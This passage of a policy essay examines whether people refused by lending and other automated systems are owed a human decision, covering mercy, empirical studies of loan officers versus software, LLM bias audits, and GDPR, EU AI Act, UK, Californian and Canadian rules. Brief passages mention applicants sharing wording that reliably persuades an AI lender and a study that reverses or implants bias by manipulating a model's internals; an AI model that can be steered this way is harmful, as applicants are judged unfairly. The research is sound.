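A person can ask for mercy without claiming that the decision was wrong. Huq describes mercy as an official's discretion to soften a legal consequence that someone would otherwise properly face. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez think it is central to a humane legal system and that nobody could automate it, even in principle. They also think role reversal makes mercy easier, because a judge who could one day be the defendant may more readily imagine being in the defendant's place.

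Huq answers that nobody is entitled to mercy, so hoping for it is a poor basis for a right. This doesn't quite follow, because a prisoner who has no right to a pardon might still have a right to ask someone with the power to grant one.

More seriously, people grant leniency unevenly. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the national sentencing guidelines. According to research that Huq cites, the differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

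Mercy has little to do with the applicant who scored 588, because refusing a new loan isn't a punishment, and a loan the applicant can't repay would be no kindness. It doesn't apply to music recommendations either, since a listener has nothing to be forgiven. It matters more to an existing borrower who has lost a job and now owes late fees. The lender could program its software to waive those fees for anyone who loses a job. Many borrowers would prefer that entitlement to having to beg, but no set of rules would cover every kind of hardship.

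### AI systems that can take in new reasons

Cen and Raghavan wrote in 2022 that most data-driven rules, if not all, had fixed inputs, whereas a human judge could take account of something new, such as a defendant's volunteer work. Scorecards still have fixed inputs, but AI systems built on large language models don't, because they can read and write ordinary text. Such a system wouldn't need a special question on the form to take account of the funeral. It could read the applicant's letter about it, ask for the undertaker's bill and the solicitor's letter about the inheritance, and work out what the applicant would owe afterwards.

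The argument that only a human can take in an unforeseen reason is therefore much weaker than it was, but the case for giving people a hearing is stronger. A lender could once say it couldn't afford to listen to all 4,000 applicants it refuses each month. That excuse no longer works if software can read their letters for a few cents each.

The lender would still have to let the system approve loans that the scorecard had refused, or talking to it could not change an applicant's result. Applicants might also manipulate the system. They can deceive a loan officer too, but a story that works on one officer may fail with the next. If every applicant deals with the same AI system, wording that persuades it once may work every time, and people will share it online.

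A system that reads letters can judge people more individually because it can take more of their circumstances into account. But neither the system nor a loan officer can remove the uncertainty that comes from chance.

Making an AI system better at conversation does little to address the worries about dignity, role reversal and blame. Shany thinks AI systems can't authentically express empathy, so a sympathetic message from one might feel like an insult. The system will never need a loan, and it can't lose its job over a bad decision. But the role-reversal worry mainly concerns courts, and a responsible director can answer for a lender's software. That leaves dignity as the main reason for a human to decide on a loan, and it applies only to applicants who want a human to decide.

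### A right to a better decision

Several of the arguments would lose much of their appeal if human decisions were less accurate than automated ones, as Huq thinks they often are. He argues that the law doesn't promise anyone a correct result. Criminal courts, for example, convict people when the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt, and so accept that some of those they convict will be innocent. For him, the important question about Catherine Taylor is whether the system that classified her was flawed, and its error in her case doesn't settle that.

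Huq also considers whether human decisions have useful side effects. They can slow the use of a dangerous power, as when an army that needs a person to approve every drone strike carries out fewer of them. They may also keep people from trusting machines too readily, limit the power of organizations that hold a lot of data, and allow the law to develop as judges meet new cases. Huq takes these benefits seriously but thinks an individual right is an unreliable way to get them, because its effects depend on who happens to use it. He thinks regular audits would guard better against blind trust in machines, and that breaking up concentrations of power would be a more direct way to limit it.

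He tentatively proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision* instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system shouldn't rely on flawed training data and should meet the common standards of its industry. He says more work is needed to define what privacy, equality and due process would require of such a system.

"Calibrated" must mean more here than it does in statistics, where a model is well calibrated if, for example, 8% of the people it assigns an 8% risk of default do default. A lender could meet that standard by assigning every borrower the average risk, which would be useless for telling them apart.

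A good system will still make mistakes, and the proposal offers little to the people the system misjudges. Until Catherine Taylor complains, the housing office may have made an honest error with a reasonable system. Once she has shown that the office confused her with someone else, it can't reasonably keep refusing her on the grounds that most of its other decisions are right. She has a claim to a correction, whether a person or software makes it.

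Huq thinks machines are unsuitable where there is too little data, where nobody has a sound measure of what matters (such as a teacher's contribution to learning), or where the decision involves ethical judgement. A bank would presumably have to let people decide whether to serve private prisons.

The law professor Cary Coglianese, writing in The Regulatory Review, endorses this approach and calls it a right to a better decision, whether from a human or a machine. He points out that some people wait years for officials to decide their cases, and that many customers are happy to deal with software. Customers who have used eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers are more likely to use eBay again than those who never had a dispute.

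People on both sides could accept a right to a better decision, since they disagree about what "better" means. Software may make better decisions if that only means making fewer mistakes. But many of the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment might say that a good decision also includes a hearing from a person, which returns to the original disagreement about whether the decision-maker must be human.

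### A human right, or other ways to protect people

Shany proposes a human right to a human decision. It would cover decisions with significant consequences, including those on credit, jobs, welfare benefits and immigration status, but not trivial ones such as what appears in a social media feed. A song recommendation would surely be trivial too. He accepts some limits, for instance where people reasonably expect automation, as with parking tickets.

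Effective human oversight or an accessible appeal could satisfy the right to a human decision-maker, as long as the human can really reconsider the decision. Shany also thinks the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR are too generous for a full human right, so a lender shouldn't be able to avoid the right just by relying on a contract or consent. The same proposed bill of rights includes a right of access to AI systems, so he isn't asking people to give up the benefits of automation.

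Part of Shany's case for a right to a human decision is that lawmakers increasingly recognize it. His *From digital rights to international human rights* lists versions of the right in European, Chinese and American state law, and in an African Union treaty that came into force in June 2023. He finds that the usual justifications for it, such as dignity, participation and accountability, resemble those for established human rights. But according to the summary of his *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), he mostly studies how people have justified the right so far and doesn't offer a new theory of what would justify it. Governments may all have adopted the same weak argument, so their agreement doesn't answer Huq.

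Huq adds up the mistakes a whole system makes and asks whether human review would reduce them, while Shany starts with one person who doesn't want a machine to decide. An applicant could accept that loan officers make more mistakes on average than a machine and still prefer a human decision. If the applicant bears the extra risk and pays for the officer's time, it is hard to see who could object. But if the lender or other borrowers bear that risk and expense, the applicant needs a better reason than preference.

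In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl reviews the motives for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He argues that the law should still protect human agency by involving people before, after and above the automated decision, as well as, or instead of, requiring someone to take part in each decision.

A lender could do this in several ways. Before making any decisions, it could ask borrowers' groups which characteristics the scorecard should use, and someone with an irregular income might explain why a single bad month means little. It could let applicants contest a refusal. A director or regulator could also have the power to switch the software off. The applicant with the funeral debt would gain most from contesting the refusal, provided that whoever read the appeal had the authority to grant the loan.

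## What human loan officers and reviewers add

The applicant with the funeral debt needs an officer who can listen and then grant the loan. But an officer with that freedom can also lend to people who won't repay, or refuse people the scorecard would have accepted. Economists have tried to measure whether officers do more good than harm, mostly using lenders' records. Much less is known about officers who only check what software has proposed, which is usually their job in human review.

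### Officers against software

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) offers the cleanest comparison of human and automated underwriting. It studies a large US car lender that introduced underwriting software in 2013, kept its human underwriters, and assigned each application to one or the other at random. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. Compared with the human underwriters' loans, the software's earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

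The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. Car dealers send each application to several competing lenders. This lender had stricter terms for risky borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter who wanted to win the deal had a reason to keep the loan just under that threshold and offer a low rate. Three years later, among risky borrowers just under the threshold, those approved by software had defaulted 38% less often than those approved by underwriters.

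The version of *Rise of the Machines* published in 2025 found that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people fell behind as the loans became riskier and more complex. This contradicts the expectation that officers are most useful in unusual cases.

The lender gained more from this than its customers did. Interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher with software, or $44 a year on a balance of $10,000, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers. The experiment compares only loans that the lender made, so it can't show whether people or software wrongly refused more applicants.

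*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring wrongful refusals. It studied a British lender that made small loans at about 600% annual interest. Between 2012 and 2014, the lender's branches assigned 45,507 first-time applicants to 254 examiners by rotation. Some examiners were stricter than others, so the researchers could estimate the profit from borderline applicants, those whom a lenient examiner would accept and a strict one would refuse. If examiners held everyone to the same standard, borderline applicants from every group should bring in about the same profit.

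Borderline immigrants brought in £570 more than borderline applicants born in Britain, and older applicants £347 more than younger ones. The examiners had therefore been refusing immigrants and older people who would have brought in more than some of the people they accepted. The study found no such difference between women and men.

The bias probably came more from the examiners' bonus than from prejudice, since the lender already matched foreign-born applicants with examiners of the same background. The bonus rose with the number of loans an examiner issued and fell if borrowers defaulted in the first few months. Immigrants and older customers were more likely to default early than other customers who were equally profitable in the long run. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that a model trained to predict long-run profit would have earned the lender 21% more per applicant and removed the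 bias. A model trained to predict early defaults would presumably have made much the same choices as the examiners, so what the lender rewarded mattered more than whether a person or a model decided.

Whether applicants got a loan also depended on the luck of which examiner they were assigned. On average, about 66% of applicants took out a loan, but the figure was roughly 50% with the strictest examiner and 86% with the most lenient. Most examiners were much closer together, but a scorecard would have treated two identical applicants alike. A refusal wasn't always bad for the applicant, since a customer who pays 600% interest for two years is very profitable for the lender but may be worse off for having borrowed.

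### Does software treat people more fairly?

*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found only limited support for the idea that online lending reduces inequality by removing prejudice in face-to-face meetings. Latino and Black borrowers in the United States paid more interest on their mortgages than other borrowers of equal risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. On mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at online lenders as at others, though online lenders had a smaller gap on some mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

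A 2019 draft of the same paper found that online lenders didn't discriminate when they approved or refused loans, but the published abstract reports only the gaps in interest rates. Traditional mortgage lenders also rely heavily on automated underwriting, so the study compares two kinds of lender rather than people with machines.

The loans in these studies predate the use of large language models in lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small, openly available models on 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had denied. Each model decided every application twice, with the applicant's finances unchanged. One version placed the home in an area with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and the other placed it in a mostly white area of the same city with similar incomes.

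Three of the four models refused the minority-area version of an application significantly more often. In the worst case, one model refused 54.7% of applications when they came from largely Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of the same applications when they came from white areas. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics didn't reliably help. The fourth model refused the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it refused both, it tended to list more reasons for the minority-area one. An applicant given those extra reasons would think they had more to fix before reapplying.

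The researchers told the models what share of the residents belonged to minorities. A sensible lender would leave that out, which would avoid part of this problem. The models were also far smaller than the strongest ones available in 2026. No loan officer judged the same pairs, so the audit can't show that people would have been fairer. Agarwal and colleagues note that in 2023 US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages and 5.8% of white ones, and that such gaps remain after researchers account for credit scores and income.

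A fair result in one test may not last. In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma 3 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate. But the names still changed its internal calculations, and by amplifying that difference, the researchers could reverse nearly all decisions of certain kinds. They could also make the model consistently biased by retraining a tiny part of it. A lender that changes a model's instructions or retrains it would need to test it again.

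Tripathy and Buckmann add that language models usually predict default less well than ordinary credit models when the data are in a table. Language models are better at getting information out of text, such as the letter about the funeral.

### What officers found out that software had missed

Officers sometimes improve on a model, and a few studies have identified what they knew that the model didn't. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 companies that sold to other businesses on credit and used a model to set each customer's credit limit. Half of the companies, chosen at random, got a slider for adjusting the model's recommendation.

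The slider improved the companies' credit risk only among private customers with neither public accounts nor a social media presence, about whom the model had little information. For other customers, the model did just as well without human help. Where several companies competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse risks, but their sales also rose, so they may have done so on purpose. These results are from 2019, and models can now use much more information.

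More recently, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 at a Chinese company that lends to small-business owners. Loan officers made all the company's lending decisions until 2020, and software made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have interviewed each borrower online for about 30 minutes, then decided with the software's recommendation in front of them.

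| Average per loan | Software's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers raised profit by about 9%, mainly by lending more, and borrowers got cheaper loans and longer to repay. The officers accepted some people the software had rejected, but rarely refused anyone it had accepted. Although they raised profit on average, the company would have earned more on about 43% of the loans by following the software.

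Officers did better when their notes mentioned the prospects of the business, relatives who could help with repayments, a recommendation from an existing customer, or the reason for a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash. The last of these resembles the funeral debt, because the software can detect that something happened and the officer can ask why. Officers did worse when the borrower came from their home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and when they asked again for figures the software had already analysed. They also did worse at the busiest hours and around national holidays, which Chen and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

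In July 2024 the company began to judge officers by the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, officers made better use of what they learned in interviews. Personal ties did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the software did more.

Nobody knows what the software's loans would have earned, so the researchers assumed that borrowers would have defaulted at the same rate on the software's terms. The company's debt collectors put pressure on borrowers through relatives and business contacts, and the company nearly always got back at least what it had lent. Generous officers might look less impressive at a lender that put less pressure on borrowers.

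People can also have an advantage when the world changes faster than a model's data. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) studied US car loans from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies were more likely to let software decide if an applicant's credit score was above certain cut-offs, so Khoei compared borrowers just above and just below them. Before the pandemic, default rates did not differ significantly between loans approved by software and loans approved by people. After it began, loans approved by software were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years.

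That estimate seems very high for a group in which only 2.7% of borrowers defaulted within three years. Crossing a cut-off changed who decided for only about 8 loans in 100, so Khoei had to scale up a small difference to produce the estimate. The direction of the effect is therefore more convincing than its size. Khoei thinks the human underwriters allowed for credit scores inflated by payment holidays and for expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest. They made smaller loans for shorter periods. In this case human judgement mostly meant stricter lending, though a refused applicant would hope for more leniency from a person.

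The lenders that used both methods passed only slightly more applications to people during the pandemic. Their underwriters were already busy, and others were hard to hire quickly. A lender that dismisses its loan officers because software does better in normal years may not be able to rehire them during a crisis.

### Lobel's puzzle

Lobel points out that lawmakers regulating AI insist more firmly on a human when the stakes are higher, even though those are the cases where better technology can prevent the most harm. In aviation, by contrast, international rules require planes to be on autopilot where they fly only 1,000 feet above one another, because pilots don't hold their height precisely enough.

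She thinks lawmakers judge AI by its failures alone when they should compare it with the people it would replace. The comparison should cover accuracy, how many people each can serve, how easily people can understand each one's decisions and detect its failures, how fast each improves, and who is liable. Where machines clearly do better, she thinks the law should sometimes forbid human intervention.

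The car-loan experiment supports her, since the software's lead was largest on the hardest loans. But the pandemic results are a warning that a model can be better on average and still fail in the year when failure does the most damage. Mistakes also take longer to notice in lending than in flying. An altimeter shows at once that a plane has drifted, but a lender waits years to learn which loans were bad and never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

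Her puzzle also depends on the assumption that people want a human because they expect fewer mistakes, but some arguments for a human have nothing to do with accuracy. A law that requires human review on request still leaves most decisions to software. The fact that software is usually right seems a poor reason to remove that safeguard. A ban on human intervention would be risky for someone whose file wrongly includes another person's missed payment, unless the lender had some other way to correct it.

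### Deciding and approving

A loan officer who reads a file, forms a view and refuses the loan has made a decision. It is much less clear that an officer who just clicks to confirm a refusal already on the screen has decided anything. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by paying someone to confirm the system's decisions.

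The EU's data protection regulators tried to prevent this in joint guidelines from 2018. Under the guidelines, human oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. This is roughly what *meaningful human involvement* means, though the reviewer also needs enough time.

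The EU court's SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen*, closes a similar loophole by treating a credit agency's score as itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a bank clerk sign every refusal wouldn't change that if the clerk simply followed the score.

The court didn't say how much reliance on the score is too much, and a high rate of agreement with it doesn't prove that reviewers weren't thinking. Suppose 2% of a lender's 400 automated refusals are wrong. A perfect reviewer would uphold 392 of them, and one who never opened a file would uphold all 400. A regulator would struggle to tell the two apart by their totals and would have to look at how they worked.

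The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026). Many said their recruitment software supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were in practice deciding which candidates progressed. Those employers may have believed they didn't need the legal safeguards for automated decisions, such as letting candidates contest the result.

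The ICO's March 2026 draft guidance would require reviewers to be trained to understand a system's logic, limits and risks. Under the guidance, as in Huq's argument about timing, designing the system in advance doesn't count as human involvement.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A reviewer with the authority to overrule software may not use that authority well. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some participants made hiring and lending choices with advice from an AI system that discriminated, and others with advice from one designed to be fair.

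The participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Choices made with the fair system were less biased, though the participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Improving the software seems to have helped more than having a professional oversee it. But this was an experiment, and a banker might take more care with a real customer who could complain.

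In a 2021 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Green similarly found little evidence that people can do what the policies ask of them. He also thought the policies could make things worse, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who supervises it, and blame that official when it fails. He would require agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

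Reviewers' performance isn't fixed, however. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. This fits with the Chinese results, because officers can question a recommendation without overruling it. The officers in China did harm when they distrusted the software's handling of figures, but helped when they asked about things it couldn't see.

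Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about the opposite failing, in which bored employees miss mistakes because the software is right most of the time. Better software could make this worse. A reviewer stays alert if one file in 20 contains a mistake, because they find one every hour or so, but if it is one in 1,000, they may go for days without finding any and may stop looking.

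### Four hundred files in a day

If the lender with 400 contested refusals a month gave them all to one officer for one eight-hour day, the officer would have 72 seconds for each file, without breaks. The officer could read the score and the main reasons for the refusal, and perhaps skim the applicant's letter, but would not have time to phone the credit bureau or ask for an undertaker's bill.

At half an hour each, the same 400 files would take 25 working days. The officer could also divide the day unevenly. Spending 30 seconds on each of 360 files would take three hours and leave seven and a half minutes for each of the other 40. That is a better use of the day if the officer, or some software, can identify the 40 that need more time. But the other 360 applicants, who asked for a person to reconsider their case, would each get only 30 seconds of review.

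The lender can find out whether 72 seconds is enough by adding test files with known mistakes to the pile. If the officer catches only 4 out of 20, the officer misses about 80% of such mistakes. In the earlier example, 100 of the 400 contested refusals were wrong. An officer with that catch rate would correct 20 of them, and the other 80 applicants would get a letter saying that a person had looked at their case and agreed with the software. They might well give up, so a poor review can leave them worse off than no review.

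### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer must have the authority to grant the loan and be able to use that authority without being punished. An officer who can only correct the data could help the applicant whose file wrongly includes someone else's missed payment, but not the one with the funeral debt, whose data are accurate. Pay matters as much as formal powers. If the lender pays officers a bonus for closing files quickly, upholding the refusal is the easiest way to earn it. If the lender blames officers for every default among the loans they grant but never for a wrongful refusal, they have little reason to grant any.

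The reviewer also needs information that didn't come from the software. A person who sees only the score and the list of reasons will usually agree with them, because nothing on the screen contradicts them. At the car lenders that Khoei describes, credit analysts assess the application themselves, without seeing everything behind the software's recommendation. A reviewer could similarly write down a provisional view from the applicant's documents before looking at the score. The reviewer would still need to see the score and the reasons afterwards, since they may reveal a mistake that the documents don't.

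Reviewers need enough time to answer the question in front of them. Checking whether a payment belongs to somebody else with the same name may take five minutes, while understanding a small business took the Chinese officers about half an hour. A lender that sets a daily quota also limits how many of these questions its reviewers can ask.

Finally, the lender should record every reversal, the reason for it and what happened next. If 30 of a month's 46 reversals come from the same error at a credit bureau, correcting it there will also help people who never complained. The record also shows whether reviewers are too generous. At 46 reversals a month, the lender would make 552 loans a year to people its software had refused. On the earlier figures, it breaks even if about 6% of them, or 34 people, default. If fewer do, the reviewers are finding good borrowers whom the scorecard missed, and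 the lender has evidence about refused applicants that would be hard to get any other way.

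## Where laws draw the line, tested on eight cases

Lawmakers have tried three ways of specifying which decisions a human must be available to review. Some laws set a standard for how serious a decision's effect must be and leave companies, regulators and courts to apply it. Others list kinds of decision, such as lending or hiring. Canada's federal government grades its own automated systems by impact and requires more human involvement at the higher grades.

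### How serious the effect must be

The GDPR's test is whether a decision has a legal effect or a similarly significant one. A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status. Draft guidance from the ICO gives fines and refusals of visas or housing support as examples. It is harder to tell which effects are "similarly significant". The GDPR's preamble gives only two examples, refused online credit and recruitment with no human involved (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026). In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection regulators added that an effect is more likely to qualify as similarly significant if it lasts a long time, changes how people behave or leads to their exclusion.

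The UK has kept this threshold but changed the rule for decisions above it. In the EU, such a decision is unlawful unless a contract, a law or explicit consent permits it. Since 5 February 2026, the UK has allowed most of these decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health data, are the main exception.

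A refused borrower gets much the same protection in Britain as in France, including human intervention on request. But a British lender no longer has to show that the contract requires automation or that the borrower consented. Misjudging whether a borderline case meets the threshold is also less serious in Britain, where the company owes the person an explanation and a review. In France, the company may have had no right to automate the decision at all.

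The ICO's draft guidance lists nine areas for organisations to consider if they are unsure, including money, work, health and housing. The last two on the list are "behaviour" and "choices". Nearly every recommender affects both, since its purpose is to influence what people choose, so an organisation still has to judge how large the effect is. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026. According to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

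In the draft, the ICO also distinguishes human decisions from those made by software. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the ICO considers that a human decision, because the software only applies a rule that a person set. If a lettings platform analyses someone's rental history and payment behaviour, the software makes the decision. A credit scorecard is more like the lettings platform.

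Suppose a lender's software refuses everyone who earns less than €20,000 a year. The lender could argue that a manager made that decision in advance, although the ICO says that designing a system doesn't count as human involvement. If that argument succeeded, an applicant on €19,900 would have fewer rights than one whom the software assessed on five characteristics, even though the cruder rule gives the first applicant more reason to complain. The final guidance would be more useful if it dealt with such cut-offs.

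### What the EU may change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would have changed Article 22 of the GDPR. It would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. A lender that relies on the article's contract exception must currently prove that automating the decision is *necessary*, which is difficult if it still employs loan officers who could make the decision. The proposal would have settled the argument over this requirement by applying the exception even when a person could have made the decision.

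The early compromise that EDRi described had dropped the change, but the Council of the EU's revised draft of 21 May 2026, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still amended the article. It restored the phrase "right not to be subject to", though it appears to have kept the Commission's point about contracts. It also kept the right to human intervention, so a refused borrower would lose little directly, while the lender would gain a much safer legal basis for using software to refuse people.

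The member states have since settled their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. Members of the European Parliament have proposed their own changes. For its *Ranking*, the campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules. Article 22 applies in its original form until the member states and Parliament agree on a text and it takes effect.

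### Lists of decisions

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and Rijo reports that the duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions that provide or deny someone financial services, housing, education, work or health care. A business must tell people in advance that it uses software to make these decisions and let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The business therefore chooses whether applicants get the opt-out or the appeal.

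These rules help borrowers less than the list suggests. California's privacy act doesn't apply to personal information covered by a federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. The rules probably matter more for job seekers and tenants.

Colorado's amended law takes effect on the same day. The 2024 version listed eight areas, including lending, insurance and legal services. Crosman reports that the amended law requires banks to disclose clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, to show refused applicants the data, and to let them correct it.

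The EU's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses, including assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and choosing whom to hire. Most of the duties fall on the companies that make or use these systems. For example, they must make it possible for people to oversee a system while it runs, but that doesn't entitle an applicant to have one of those people decide their case.

Article 86 of the Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on a system on the list and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The effect test excludes minor cases involving listed systems, so the right is narrower than it would be under either condition alone. A lawmaker could instead have used the effect test to add serious cases that the list had missed.

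Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties for credit scoring and hiring now start on 2 December 2027. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission had wanted the date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament insisted on a fixed one.

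It is less clear whether the postponement affects the right to an explanation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, says the new dates cover the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But the definition of high-risk systems is in one of the postponed sections, and a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until that definition applies. A refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR, which already gives them a right to an explanation of a solely automated decision.

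The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, has the shortest list, with creditworthiness assessments as its only item. If an assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation, a chance to respond, and a review of both the assessment and the decision.

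The directive's "involves" covers far more than the GDPR's "solely", so a bank can't escape the directive by having a clerk confirm every refusal. In 2018, Zuiderveen Borgesius gave a good reason for such broad coverage when he wrote that many of the risks are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated.

The directive generally covers credit only up to €100,000 and excludes home mortgages, which have their own, older directive. That directive requires a lender to tell a refused applicant if it based the refusal on automated processing, but doesn't give the applicant a matching right to human intervention. So someone refused a credit card with a €1,500 limit has a clearer right to a human review than a family refused a €300,000 mortgage. If a clerk with little time confirmed the mortgage refusal, the family would first have to show that the clerk's involvement wasn't meaningful.

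### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. Before using a system, a department must answer a questionnaire about what the system does and its safeguards, and the score places the system at one of four levels. The levels range from Level I, where effects are slight, brief and easy to reverse, to Level IV, where they are severe and permanent. Software may decide alone at the first two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. Departments must also explain more at higher levels, from a general account of common results to reasons with every refusal.

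This method comes closest to weighing the stakes as earlier sections did, because its questionnaire asks about the reversibility and duration of the impact as well as its size. But its levels still have sharp cutoffs. Level III, which requires a human decision-maker, begins just above 50% of the maximum impact score. A system that scores 55% falls in Level III, but if the department earns at least 80% of the marks available for safeguards, the method takes 15% off the system's score. The system then drops to Level II, where a human decision-maker is no longer compulsory. Good safeguards may make mistakes rarer, but they don't reduce what a person loses when the system wrongly refuses them.

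The Canadian government has also treated approvals differently from refusals. Its immigration department has used software to find straightforward visitor-visa applicants eligible, while officers handled the rest and only an officer could refuse anyone. If the lender with 10,000 applications a month did the same, its officers would spend 2,000 hours reading 4,000 files, compared with 5,000 hours if they had to decide every application. On the earlier figures, that is still far more than the reviews were worth for ordinary loans, but it could make sense for mortgages, where a wrong refusal costs much more.

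### Recommenders and the off switch

The laws that specifically cover recommender systems don't give anyone a right to have a human choose what they see. Under Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must set out in their terms the main factors behind their recommendations and any ways to change them. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. A user who picks that version might see the newest or most popular videos, but software still puts them in order.

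These articles cover platforms that publish what their users upload, such as YouTube. A streaming service that licenses its catalogue from record companies may fall outside them, at least for the licensed music.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, are broader. Providers must tell users that they use such an algorithm and explain its basic workings. They must also let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels used to target them. China's Personal Information Protection Law covers both song recommendations and loan decisions in a single article. People can refuse marketing and other content targeted at their personal characteristics. If an automated decision has a major influence on their rights and interests, they can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone.

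Being able to turn off music recommendations suits a listener better than having a human make them. An off switch costs the service very little and works immediately. It would be useless to a loan applicant, because switching off the scorecard doesn't get them a loan.

Musicians need different protections from these laws, because a listener's off switch may not bring them any plays. The Digital Services Act entitles them to reasons when a platform that hosts uploads removes their work. Unless the platform is a small business, they can also complain, and it must not decide the complaint by automated means alone. An older EU regulation gives similar rights to businesses that sell through online marketplaces, including an explanation of how the marketplace ranks them. Rijo notes that the Commission proposed to repeal most of that regulation. The Council of the EU's May draft would keep the provisions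 on ranking, suspensions and complaints.

### Eight cases

The table applies the three criteria from earlier sections (stakes, public-service mandate and exit) to eight decisions that software might make about someone in the EU. The last column gives the demand the criteria seem to support, regardless of current law.

| Decision | Stakes | Mandate | Exit | What the person can reasonably demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
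| Next song | Seconds of irritation | Usually none | Skip it | An off switch and a public account of the ranking |
| Removal of a musician's catalogue | Months of income, perhaps an audience | None | Poor if one service dominates | Specific reasons, and human review before removal unless the matter is urgent |
| Loan advert shown or withheld | Usually small, but can add up across a group | Weak, and owed to the community | Good for people who know what else exists | An audit of who sees which adverts |
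| Hold on a €20 card payment | Usually minutes of inconvenience | Strong for payments | Another card, or cash | A quick way to confirm the payment, and a person to call if that fails |
| Refused phone contract | Modest, but the same score may count elsewhere | Weak | Prepaid service or another operator | An explanation, correction of data, and a short review if the facts are in dispute |
| Refused credit card | Moderate | Moderate for a bank | Other lenders, often with the same credit file | An explanation and human review on request |
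| Closed bank account | High and immediate | Strong | Slow, and the next bank may refuse too | Notice, reasons, and a person's judgement before the closure |
| Refused mortgage | Very high; the home may go to another buyer | Moderate for a bank | Other lenders, but little time | An explanation and a review by someone who can approve the loan before the deadline |

None of the eight cases supports a rule that software must never take part. Even in the case of the closed account, software could raise the suspicion, but the customer needs a person to look at the facts before the money becomes hard to reach. If the bank had to stop a fraud within seconds, it could freeze the account first and have someone check it the same day.

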